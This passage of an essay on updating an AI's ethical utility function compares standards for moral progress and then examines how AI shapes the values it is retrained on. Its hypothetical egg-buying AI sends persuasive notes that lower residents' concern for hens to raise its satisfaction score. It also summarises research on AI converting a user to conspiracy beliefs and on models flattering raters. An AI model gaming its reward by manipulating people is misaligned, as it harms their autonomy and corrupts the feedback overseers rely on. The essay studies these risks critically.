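$$\text{distance} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}$$

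Here $\delta$ is the most the population's values can move between consecutive rounds. If the city keeps five rounds of jurors and $\delta$ is 0.1, old jurors add at most 0.2 to the distance. Keeping only the latest round reduces that to zero, but the jury is then a fifth of the size and represents the population less reliably. The limit also doesn't show whether the population's values are moving in a good direction.

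Freedman calls the test a proof of concept and concedes that the hand-set weights largely determine the winners within each century. The test also skipped the resource-intensive first stage, because it used the six concerns as ready-made scoring functions instead of learning them. It therefore provides no evidence about how well functions learned from real people would last.

When asked about witchcraft, the twentieth-century jury most often chose, under all four rules, an answer that called punishing witches the magistrate's plain duty. Few real people in a country like twentieth-century Britain would have agreed, largely because they didn't believe in witches. The simulated jurors had weights for purity and authority but no way to represent a belief about whether witchcraft exists, so they couldn't correct the mistake.

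Shared functions learned from real people could have similar gaps. If almost nobody in 2030 disagreed about hens, the functions learned that year might not include hen welfare. Even if new residents in 2040 answered every question honestly, no combination of weights would then make the jury take account of the cages. Somebody would have to notice the omission, and the city would have to repeat the first stage and pay for it again.

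## How to tell an improvement from a mere change

An AI that tracked its society's values perfectly would also follow every change for the worse. Anyone who calls an update a refinement therefore needs a plausible standard and good evidence that the update met it. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), sets the same two requirements for judging moral progress.

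We can compare standards by applying them to the abolition of slavery, which nearly everyone now regards as progress. The British Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire, and the United States ended it in 1865. We can also apply them to an imagined reversal, in which a country brings slavery back a century after abolishing it and its citizens gradually come to think that this was right. A good standard should count the abolition as an improvement and the restoration as a change for the worse.

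This test assumes that slavery is wrong, just as engineers who check a new thermometer in boiling water already know what it should read. But citizens of the restored slave society could run the same test with the restoration as their known case of progress. A standard is more convincing if it distinguishes abolition from restoration by something that both sides would have to admit.

### A measure agreed in advance

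Aliman and Kester want society to agree, before anyone writes the utility function, on how it will judge the results. Their suggested measures include people's satisfaction with the AI over time, people's well-being, and the extent to which people perceive someone harming a vulnerable victim.

Agreeing on a measure of success in advance prevents officials from later picking whichever number happened to improve. Suppose the city chooses satisfaction with school lunches, on a scale from 0 to 10, and tries new weights in half its schools. If satisfaction falls from 7 to 5 in those schools and stays at 7 in the others, the new weights probably caused the fall. The city can't then call the update a success because costs fell.

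Slavery is a harder test. Suppose a society has 80 free people and 20 enslaved people, and everyone rates their own well-being from 0 to 10:

| | 80 free people | 20 enslaved, later freed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before abolition | 8 | 2 | 6.8 |
| After abolition | 7 | 5 | 6.6 |

The freed people gain 3 points each, but the other 80 lose 1 point each because sugar and cotton cost more. The average falls, so by this measure abolition was a mistake and bringing slavery back would be a refinement. If the other 80 lost only half a point each, the average would rise to 7.0 and both conclusions would reverse. So whether abolition counts as an improvement by this measure depends on how much the higher prices bother the other 80.

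The scores may also be false. Enslaved people who expect a whipping for complaining, or who have given up hope of anything better, might report a 5 instead of a 2. The average before abolition would then be 7.4, higher than the average after abolition in either version. And if the survey covers only citizens, it leaves out the enslaved.

A society could instead judge by its worst-off group, whose score rises from 2 to 5 with abolition and would fall again if slavery were restored. This gives the right result as long as the worst off can answer honestly. But choosing this measure over the average is a moral decision, and slaveholders would hardly have agreed to it in advance.

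Perceived harm would be an even worse measure of improvement. When the British public turned against the slave trade, people perceived more harm than their grandparents had, although the ships had not become crueller. By this measure, their moral awakening would look like a decline, while a society that got used to slavery again would appear to improve because it would perceive less harm.

The stable, happy society that Aliman and Kester imagine might eventually become one in which everyone acts in line with everyone's intuitions. That ideal would rule out slavery while the enslaved objected to it, but would allow it if their society had taught them to accept it.

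### Moral conjectures and refutation

Aliman and Kester could answer that a society never has to prove its function right. In *Moral programming*, they follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all human knowledge is fallible. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Aliman and Kester apply this reasoning to morality and call the permanent possibility of being wrong "epistemic dizziness".

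On this view, a society can start from any reasonable, well-tried set of values and then look for faults in it. Aliman and Kester suggest making rival utility functions compete in simulations, including functions that people design to challenge their own values.

This is a good argument for keeping the function open to revision. It also gives a society some reason not to enslave anyone, because enslaved people can't easily publish their objections. But it isn't clear what observation could refute a moral claim the way a black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

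Some of the claims that slavery's defenders made could be refuted. Slaveholders argued that enslaved people were happier than workers in the North, because an owner would not turn them out when the price of cotton fell. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' podcast interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, the philosopher replies that enslaved people kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south and ask for an owner. Abraham Lincoln drew on his own life to answer the claim in a note that Teaching American History publishes as *Fragment on Free Labor*. He had been a hired labourer twenty-five years earlier, and he observed that the hired labourer of yesterday works for himself today and will hire others tomorrow.

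A slaveholder could accept all of this and still maintain that the happiness of enslaved people matters less than the price of cotton. His opponents would call that monstrous. A black swan can refute the claim that all swans are white because both sides can see it. The opponents' judgement is supposed to refute the slaveholder's view in the same way, but he doesn't share it.

Science has a milder form of this problem. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that an observation can seem to refute a true conjecture if the assumptions behind the observation are wrong. Scientists can check those assumptions with another experiment. In ethics, though, the observations are largely people's moral reactions, which an ethical update is meant to improve.

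The restored slave society could also call abolition a conjecture that it had tested for a hundred years and refuted, citing the price of sugar as evidence. Fallibilism would require the citizens to keep an open mind about that conclusion, but would not show that it was wrong.

Fallibilism implies that each update should be easy to undo and that the city should write down beforehand what would change its mind. A study could refute the claim that hens in cages feel very little, but not the claim that hens don't matter.

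### Reflective equilibrium

Even if no observation can refute a moral view, a conflict with the holder's other beliefs might. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed adjusting moral principles and judgements about particular cases to fit each other, and called the result reflective equilibrium.

Take an American in 1800 who believes three things:

- All people have a right to freedom.
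- The enslaved are people in the full sense.
- Slavery is permissible.

These beliefs can't all be true. Suppose he considers them one at a time and keeps each belief that is consistent with those he has already kept. In the order above, he ends up rejecting slavery. If he starts with the permissibility of slavery and then accepts the right to freedom, he has to deny that the enslaved are fully people. If he starts with the permissibility of slavery again but then accepts their humanity, he has to give up the universal right to freedom. The same three beliefs can therefore lead him to three different consistent equilibria, depending on the order in which he considers them.

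Americans of the time reached all three. Abolitionists rejected slavery, and many of their opponents denied that Black people had full human capacities. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer who defended slavery, openly attacked the idea that all men are created equal.

Rawls's method is subtler than this example, because people weigh all their beliefs together and tend to give up the ones they are least sure of. But an inconsistency shows only that some belief has to go, not which one, and a man who grew up on a plantation may be surer that slavery is right than he is of any principle. The restored slave society could be in equilibrium too, once its citizens had given up their belief in a right to freedom.

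The city could at least test whether the order in which residents consider evidence affects its updates. It could randomly divide residents into three large groups and present the same evidence about hens to each group in a different order. If the groups settled on weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, the order would have made little difference, but if they settled on 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, whoever set the order would in effect be choosing the weight.

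### Coherent extrapolated volition

Idealisation asks what a person would want if they knew more or reasoned better. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, applied this idea to the whole of humanity. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew what was inside.

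Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. He described three things that make an extrapolation less reliable:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when a person could develop in several directions.
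- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain both if they got a banana and if they didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.

In Yudkowsky's measure of agreement, a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also thought that extrapolated wishes should be able to stop an action more easily than start one. A warning from a wiser self deserves attention even if nobody can follow the reasons, but a positive instruction needs better support. Later in the same essay, he worried that such rules could make the system too hard to change, and no longer wanted them fixed from the start.

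Slavery is one of Yudkowsky's examples. He wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to discover which of today's normal practices people will one day regard as crimes. His proposal has a clear advantage over a survey of satisfied citizens, because the AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, including the enslaved. It would also remove the false beliefs that many slaveholders relied on. So there is good reason to expect abolition to pass this test and the restoration to fail. Animals would not be included at the start. Yudkowsky would let humanity's extrapolated wishes decide whether to give chimpanzees a say in the next round, and hens would also depend on human goodwill.

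People's reactions would be a poor test of whether a change is an improvement. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between Black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. But a society that restored slavery would horrify its ancestors too, so we can't use their horror to tell growth from corruption.

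Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions of the procedure might lead to different stable endpoints. He would be content with any of them "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". But people disagree about which places are nice, and the procedure was supposed to help with that disagreement.

The historian Christopher Brown argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. In many societies, some people questioned slavery and enslaved people sometimes attacked it, but he finds no lasting and successful moral campaign against it before the one in eighteenth-century Britain. If societies tended to reject slavery as they matured, we would expect several independent campaigns. This is some evidence against the hope that ordinary updates, one after another, will converge on the right answer by themselves.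 It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because no real society has had the knowledge or the time that he gives his idealised people.

### Who chooses the idealisation?

Many procedures could count as idealising a person, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any one of them is uniquely authoritative.

A procedure that gives people all the facts would not settle how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition about a case. A person who knew everything would also need a mind so vast that their wishes might make no sense to their original self.

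Suppose instead that we idealise each person's judgement by the procedure that person already trusts. People can be torn between procedures, and some trust bad ones. A slaveholder might say that he would judge best after a year of prayer with his preacher, who teaches that God ordained slavery.

Asking which procedure the idealised person would trust is circular, because that person's judgement is itself the product of such a procedure. It is like judging a drug meant to improve people's morals by the opinions of those who have taken it, when even victims of thorough brainwashing can be grateful for it.

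The problem can arise without anything so sinister. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist would call this change corruption before reading the book and insight afterwards. Someone has to decide whether the altruist's idealised self has read it, and neither the facts nor the altruist's present values clearly settle the matter.

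Carlsmith thinks idealisation can still be useful. Idealised versions of a person might disagree about a great deal but agree that certain choices would be mistakes. He treats them as advisers and leaves the decision with the actual person.

A city could apply this by accepting an important update only if it passed several different procedures. One group of residents might study the evidence, another might hear from the people affected, and a third might answer, wait a year and answer again. A plan to restore slavery would probably fail when citizens had to hear from the people about to lose their freedom. But this rule would block some good updates too. In a slave society, abolition might have failed under whichever procedure the planters preferred.

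### Kitcher's inclusive conversation

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks a society makes moral progress by solving problems rather than by approaching an ideal endpoint. Similarly, a city can improve its drains without knowing what perfect drains would be like.

To identify and solve these problems, Kitcher proposes an ideal conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected. Participants have to engage with each other's feelings as well as their arguments. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* explains that he builds on Kant, Rawls and Habermas but intends his method for real people to use.

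This standard distinguishes abolishing slavery from restoring it. If enslaved people had been included in the conversation, the participants would have identified slavery as a problem at once, and a conversation about restoring it would have to include the people it would enslave. Being outnumbered would not weaken their objection, although it did reduce the weight of their suffering in the average of well-being.

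Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, questions who should take part in Kitcher's conversation. Kitcher wants it to include everyone but also wants participants to have certain virtues, and many slaveholders would not have listened to enslaved people with sympathy. If the organisers exclude such slaveholders, their own moral views help to determine the result. Including the slaveholders, however, may prevent any agreement.

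*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines the bolder idea that following a good procedure could itself be progress, not only a means to it. Philosophers would identify the procedure by studying clear historical examples of moral progress, but they would first have to decide which examples are clear. Philosophers in the restored slave society could treat the restoration as a clear example and derive a different procedure from it.

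In his 2025 book *The Rich and the Poor*, Kitcher argues for bringing ethical inquiry back into policymaking. For the egg-buying AI, his approach would mean listing everyone an update affects, including farm workers and egg producers, and finding someone to represent the hens. A serious complaint could then start an update before the next scheduled one. Including everyone may also give the city's decision more authority, though the decision could still be mistaken.

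### Abolition as an experiment

Anderson trusts conversation less, because powerful people can talk indefinitely without changing anything. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023), she asks how anyone can recognise moral progress without assuming the answer they prefer. She proposes examining how the change came about. If people learned something on the way to a new norm, that is a reason to think the norm is better. She describes two methods, reducing bias and "experiments in living", in which people try out different rules and see whether they can live with them.

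Anderson's example of bias is Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem. He thought women should have equal rights immediately, because denying them those rights was unjust. He also thought slavery violated people's rights, yet he proposed to phase it out over decades to protect the economy and the owners' fortunes. Anderson attributes the difference to bias, which his good principles and careful reasoning did not remove.

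Anderson's remedy is for people without power to hold the powerful to account. Enslaved people broke tools, walked off plantations, escaped and published accounts of what they had suffered, while abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. She counts all of this as moral evidence. On her view, principles of right and wrong are those everyone could accept, and each escape was a sign that someone did not accept slavery. She compares these methods to double-blind trials in medicine, which make a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing it.

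Abolition was also an experiment, because nobody knew what would replace slavery. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people contested the terms of their work. In all three, their participation led to more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. In Jamaica, for example, the British plan required freed field workers to keep working for their former owners for six years, mostly without pay. The colony ended the scheme after four years, under pressure from campaigners and the workers.

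A partial reversal followed. From the 1870s onwards, Southern states in America gradually took the vote away from most Black citizens and imposed segregation, while white mobs attacked people who resisted. The white politicians who began this called it "Redemption", so they saw it as an improvement. But they achieved it by shutting out the people most likely to object, whereas abolition had brought more people into the argument. Anderson's approach therefore leads to different judgments of the two changes, based on facts that even a supporter of segregation would have to admit.

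He could still deny that the excluded people's objections mattered. Anderson's assumption that moral rules must be acceptable to everyone who lives under them is itself a moral claim. It assumes less than the conclusion that slavery is wrong, but it still partly begs the question.

Popular pressure is also an unreliable sign of progress. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a commentary on Anderson's work, notes that social movements can be reactionary as well as progressive. Anderson's evidence comes mainly from slavery, where the victims could organise. Laws now protect infants and animals, who never campaigned for protection, so resistance by the victims can't be essential to moral progress.

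Hens can't petition, but their behavior can provide evidence a little like that of the people who escaped north. For example, animal scientists have measured how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest. An update process based on Anderson's approach would look for such evidence and try new rules on a few farms before adopting them everywhere. It would also protect farm workers who reported that the rules were failing, because producers would gain most from their silence.

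### Security and threat

In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that humans evolved a flexible response to danger. People who detect threats from outsiders while growing up tend to develop an "exclusivist" morality that favours their own group. In safer conditions, a more inclusive morality can develop. In their later book, *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, they call inclusive morality a luxury good because it is likely to become widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions.

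In *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, their review of the book, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) stress that people's moral circle also shrinks when they perceive their conditions as threatening, even if the threat isn't real. Demagogues can exploit this, as The New York Review of Books noted when discussing the theory. A frightened society could therefore bring back slavery without anyone having found a new argument for it.

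Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence*, objects that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to "evolutionary conservatives", who think human psychology tightly limits moral progress. Sauer argues that if inclusive morality lasts only in favourable conditions, the conservatives are largely right.

Even if the theory is correct, it explains moral changes without justifying them. People can ignore the suffering of outsiders when they are afraid and real dangers when they are comfortable. The theory gives the clearest reason to distrust a change when the change came from fear based on a false belief.

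The city should therefore record the circumstances in which residents changed their minds. Suppose their average weight on hen welfare fell from 0.5 to 0.2 during a month when a false rumour of food shortages was spreading. Officials could wait for the rumour to die down and ask again before changing the AI. Banning all updates during emergencies would go too far, since a real emergency can expose a mistake. If Buchanan and Powell are right, the city might also do more for hens by making sure that no family has to worry about affording food than by showing residents another film about cages.

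### What realists, constructivists and relativists can mean by "refine"

All of these standards leave open what makes a moral judgement correct. Philosophers disagree about this, and their disagreement affects what it means to refine a function.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, refining the function means bringing it closer to those truths. A realist can say that restoring slavery would be a mistake even if every citizen, including the enslaved, came to endorse it, and most people want to be able to say this. But nobody can inspect moral truths directly. Well-being, consistency and open argument are at best signs of them, and a realist has to explain why these signs are reliable.

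Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept from a suitable standpoint or after a suitable procedure. Anderson's account of right and wrong is constructivist. On this view, refining the function means bringing it closer to what people would accept under those conditions, but constructivists disagree about how much that depends on people's starting values. Kantian constructivists think that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to respecting others who can reason, which would rule out slavery whatever values people start with. This commitment would give less protection to hens, which can't reason in this way. Other constructivists think that the outcome depends on a person's starting values, so a perfectly consistent slaveholder may have made no mistake.

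Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person. They can still talk of refinement, because a society can fall short of its own standards. In 1852 Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave, and accused Americans of betraying the principles they were celebrating. A relativist can agree with him and count abolition as a refinement by American standards. But once the restored slave society has abandoned those principles, the relativist has to say that the restoration was right by the society's new standards and wrong by its old ones, and that no further fact determines which verdict is correct.

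### Can a non-normative framework promise enhancement?

In one sense, Aliman and Kester can promise ethical enhancement and stay non-normative, because their promise can be conditional. If a society chooses a standard, the loop will help the function meet that standard. A slave society that chose the satisfaction of slave owners as its standard could get this kind of enhancement too.

Aliman and Kester seem to want something stronger. In *Moral programming*, they write that the loop could improve people's moral conjectures, and they describe both a society's morality and any model of it as fallible. Researchers can discover through purely descriptive work that a model misrepresents what a society values. But the society's values can be mistaken only if there is something for them to be mistaken about, and a purely descriptive framework can't supply that.

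They could instead give up neutrality on a few points and openly assume that moral judgements are usually better when people know the facts, hear from everyone affected and can criticise the result without fear. A utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept these assumptions, which are much weaker than a complete moral theory. The same assumptions would have counted heavily against slavery, which depended on silencing the people it harmed. Covering hens would require the further assumption that their suffering matters even though they will never take part in the argument.

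## How AI changes the values it is updated from

Even people who know the facts and can criticise freely may judge badly if an AI has shaped what they care about. By the time the city updates its egg-buying AI, residents have spent a year eating the lunches it chose and reading its explanations. If this has changed what they value, the city will write the change into the utility function, and the AI will act on values it helped produce.

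### Winning approval by changing people

Suppose the city pays the manufacturer according to residents' satisfaction, one of the measures Aliman and Kester suggest for checking a function. The manufacturer trains the AI to maximise total satisfaction over two years. Cage eggs still score 10 for low cost and 2 for hen welfare, and free-range eggs score 6 and 8. Residents give each goal a weight of 0.5, and their satisfaction equals the weighted score of the eggs the schools serve.

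If the AI buys free-range eggs in both years, satisfaction is 7 each year, or 14 in total. It could instead buy cage eggs and send parents a monthly note about the money saved, with a picture of a contented hen. Satisfaction is then 6 in the first year. But if the notes lower the weight on hen welfare to 0.1 by the time of the update, satisfaction in the second year is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and the total is 15.2. The AI gets a higher total by sending the notes, although two years of cage eggs are worth only 12 by the residents' original weights.

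The AI can reach this result without any bias against hens, because the eggs on sale can give someone who cares only about cost a satisfaction of 10, but someone who cares only about hens at most 8. Nobody has to plan the manipulation either. If the manufacturer tried ten versions of the note and kept the one followed by the highest satisfaction, it could choose the picture of the contented hen without knowing why it worked.

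Freezing the function between updates gives some protection, because an AI that maximised the old weights would have no reason to send the notes. That protection disappears once someone rewards the AI for how people feel after the update.

### Reward functions that an AI can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. They write the reward as $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change $\theta$ as well as the world:

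$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The transition probability is the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action. Aliman and Kester's formula also makes scores depend on a mental state and, in its stricter version, on time, but it doesn't represent the AI as a cause of lasting changes in how people judge.

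In one example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea and scores the first showing at −100, but seeing the material makes him a believer, and he scores every later showing at +100. The total becomes positive at the third showing, so an AI that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him if it plans far enough ahead. Before his conversion, Bob wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he were to become a believer, whereas afterwards he wants it always to do so, even if he were to stop believing. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no single policy is best by both standards.

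Most people would side with the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. A resident might hate the first film she sees about caged hens and score it at −100, then come to care about hens and be glad of every further film. The scores alone therefore can't separate manipulation from education, the distinction that Edelman and colleagues want models of value to capture.

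The designer has to decide which version of a person does the scoring. For the city's eggs, the two-year totals would be:

| Weights used for scoring | Free-range eggs, no notes | Cage eggs with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (0.5 in both years) | 14 | 12 |
| Current (0.5, then 0.1) | 14 | 15.2 |
| Final (0.1 for both years) | 14 | 18.4 |

Using people's current weights rewards the notes, which lose 1 point in the first year but gain 2.2 in every later year. Recommender systems that learn from clicks use roughly this method, which sounds respectful. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible reward functions and irreversible influence. An AI that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to influence people if their average score afterwards is higher than it could be without the influence.

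The case for using final weights is that people often judge best in hindsight, but this choice gives the AI even more reason to change those weights. It would score higher with the notes than without them within a single year, 9.2 against 7, as long as the notes took effect before residents gave their verdict. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual training of language models on human feedback, where raters judge a finished answer and a model can earn a higher rating by flattering them or hiding information.

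Using people's initial weights removes the reward for the notes, but it also stops the AI from following people who change their minds for good reasons. If residents had started with a weight of 0.1 because they believed that hens feel very little, the AI would keep buying cage eggs after they learned otherwise. It might even try to change them back, just as an AI that started when Bob was a believer would reconvert him whenever he lost his faith.

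An AI that keeps serving people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not be enough to prevent such problems. At the next update, the converted Bob will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. Likewise, the city's survey would accurately record a weight of 0.1, and officials could truthfully say that the function was tracking public opinion.

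Making the AI plan less far ahead also has drawbacks. The notes lose 6 to 7 when scored over one year with the current weights. But an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which attracts people now and loses their trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each. One of their own proposals accepts a plan only if every version of the person that could arise would rate it at least as highly as having no AI. If a human buyer would have chosen free-range eggs, the AI could switch to a cheaper free-range supplier, which residents would welcome at either weight, but not to cage eggs, because residents at 0.5 would object. The rule also protects a bad status quo, since residents at 0.1 would veto free-range eggs if the human buyer would have chosen cage eggs.

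### How far AI moves opinions

The notes in the example cut a weight from 0.5 to 0.1, which is probably more than a few messages could do. But conversations with AI have shifted opinions substantially in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to persuade British adults on political issues, with 76,977 participants in total. A conversation of about nine minutes with one of the leading models of the time moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about 4.

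Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This makes corrections harder to recognise. A resident who changes a weight after hearing twenty new claims from an AI seems to have corrected a mistake, but several of those claims may be false.

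AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people and real petitions, on topics that included animal welfare. In the second experiment, talking with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers paid participants, and an AI might struggle to hold people's attention without payment.

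The approaches that produced the most signatures were not the ones that changed attitudes most, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A city that took a surge of petitions as a sign of changing values might therefore raise a weight even though nobody had changed their mind.

An AI can influence people without arguing with them. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as those who wrote without AI.

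*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports two further experiments on slanted autocomplete suggestions, with 2,582 participants. Participants' own attitudes moved towards the assistant's by about half a point on a five-point scale, even if they did not accept the suggestions, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The experiments measured these attitudes in a survey after the writing task, so the shift may have faded later.

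*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an AI with an ethical function. The researchers built one chatbot that reasoned from duties and another that reasoned from consequences, and 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them. The researchers estimated how strongly each person rejected harm as such, and how strongly they favoured the best outcome, by comparing responses to harmful acts that bring a large benefit with responses to similar acts that don't.

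Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the first measure and 0.98 on the second, with each group leaning towards its chatbot's view. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. A gap of 0.53 means that the average person who had talked with the duty-based chatbot rejected harm more strongly than about 70 per cent of the other group. The final round used the same dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their answers. Teng and colleagues also found changes that lasted two weeks, and they cite earlier research in which conformity to other people's views faded within about three days.

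Lyu and colleagues then tested whether the effect extended to politics. After 274 Americans had worked through the dilemmas, with or without a chatbot, they considered 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had never discussed. The duty-based chatbot strengthened people's objections to harm, which appeared to make them less willing to vote for each of the 11, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The other chatbot had no such indirect effect. The analysis can't rule out that something else links strong objections to harm with opposition to new policies. If the result holds, though, an AI could change residents' views on farming without mentioning hens, and an auditor who searched its messages for slanted claims about hens would miss this influence.

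### The lock-in hypothesis

Most of this research measures only AI's influence on people. When people also influence AI, small errors can grow. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed, and their own judgements became more biased.

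Over many rounds, this process could end in value lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives dwindle. Freedman gives the example of an AI built in 1956 with its makers' values and used as widely as language models are today. Qiu and colleagues argue that lock-in can happen even if the AI keeps learning from people, because the AI and the people both count the same evidence twice.

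In one model, an AI and a group of people estimate an unknown quantity, such as how much a caged hen suffers. Each person keeps making observations, which are noisy but right on average. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI. They become more confident in their opinions, the AI learns those opinions again, and the cycle repeats.

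Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means that they trust it as much as their own. If $N$ counts the people and the AI together, the group locks in to a false belief when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which recycled evidence grows on each pass through the loop. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the recycled evidence fades and the group approaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4. Recycled evidence from the earliest observations then quadruples on each pass, and new observations arrive too slowly to correct it, so the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer.

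A larger society does not necessarily cross that threshold more easily, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. Their example also assumes that people never talk to each other and never discount what the AI says because it learned from them. Like Condorcet's theorem, it assumes that the question has a correct answer. If there is no correct answer about how much weight hens' suffering deserves, the model can show only that a society would become certain, not that it would be mistaken.

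Qiu and colleagues also had a language model play 100 people who consulted an authority that learned only from them. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. The simulated people received no outside evidence, so they had little reason to change course.

The data from real users are mixed. The researchers analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version, which is consistent with the new versions having absorbed users' ideas and feeding them back. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for other differences, all six measures of variety declined, but only two declined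 clearly.

Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what caused the drops. People's messages to a chatbot can also cover a narrower range of concepts without the people agreeing more, since two people can discuss only abortion and still disagree about it.

### Agreement as a self-fulfilling prophecy

Aliman and Kester welcome one kind of AI influence on values. They hope AI will help make their happy, stable society a "self-fulfilling prophecy". Moral judgements there would grow more alike because their inputs would be more similar, as people would share good memories, live among contented neighbours and often feel well. The remaining differences would come mainly from biology.

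This doesn't follow for every question. Two contented residents can still disagree about cages if one of them grew up on a poultry farm. Aliman and Kester also note that dyadic morality predicts that discussing harm can polarise people's judgements over time, which works against convergence. The prophecy requires the utility function to influence the variety of human morality, but earlier in the same paper they assume that it has no such influence and infer that the function itself must become more varied.

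The stronger objection is that a society with fewer dissenters has fewer people who might notice its mistakes. Suppose a new type of barn has a hidden fault, and each resident has a 1 per cent chance of spotting it. If 300 residents inspect it independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If their outlooks have merged into ten, the chance is less than 10 per cent. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) likewise treats diversity in decision-making as both good in itself and necessary for correcting errors.

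A defender could answer that agreement is no loss when it comes from learning. A society is no worse off when nobody in it defends slavery, and if Buchanan and Powell are right about security, contented people may care more about outsiders. But Aliman and Kester expect agreement to come from similar lives, and people with similar lives tend to overlook the same things. The checks they propose would not reveal these shared oversights, because satisfaction would probably rise as residents became more alike, whether or not they had grown wiser.

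### Measuring values away from the AI

To find out what residents value without the AI's influence, the city would have to do more than switch it off on the day of the survey. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes simulated medical diagnosis experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI went on to make the same kind of error without it.

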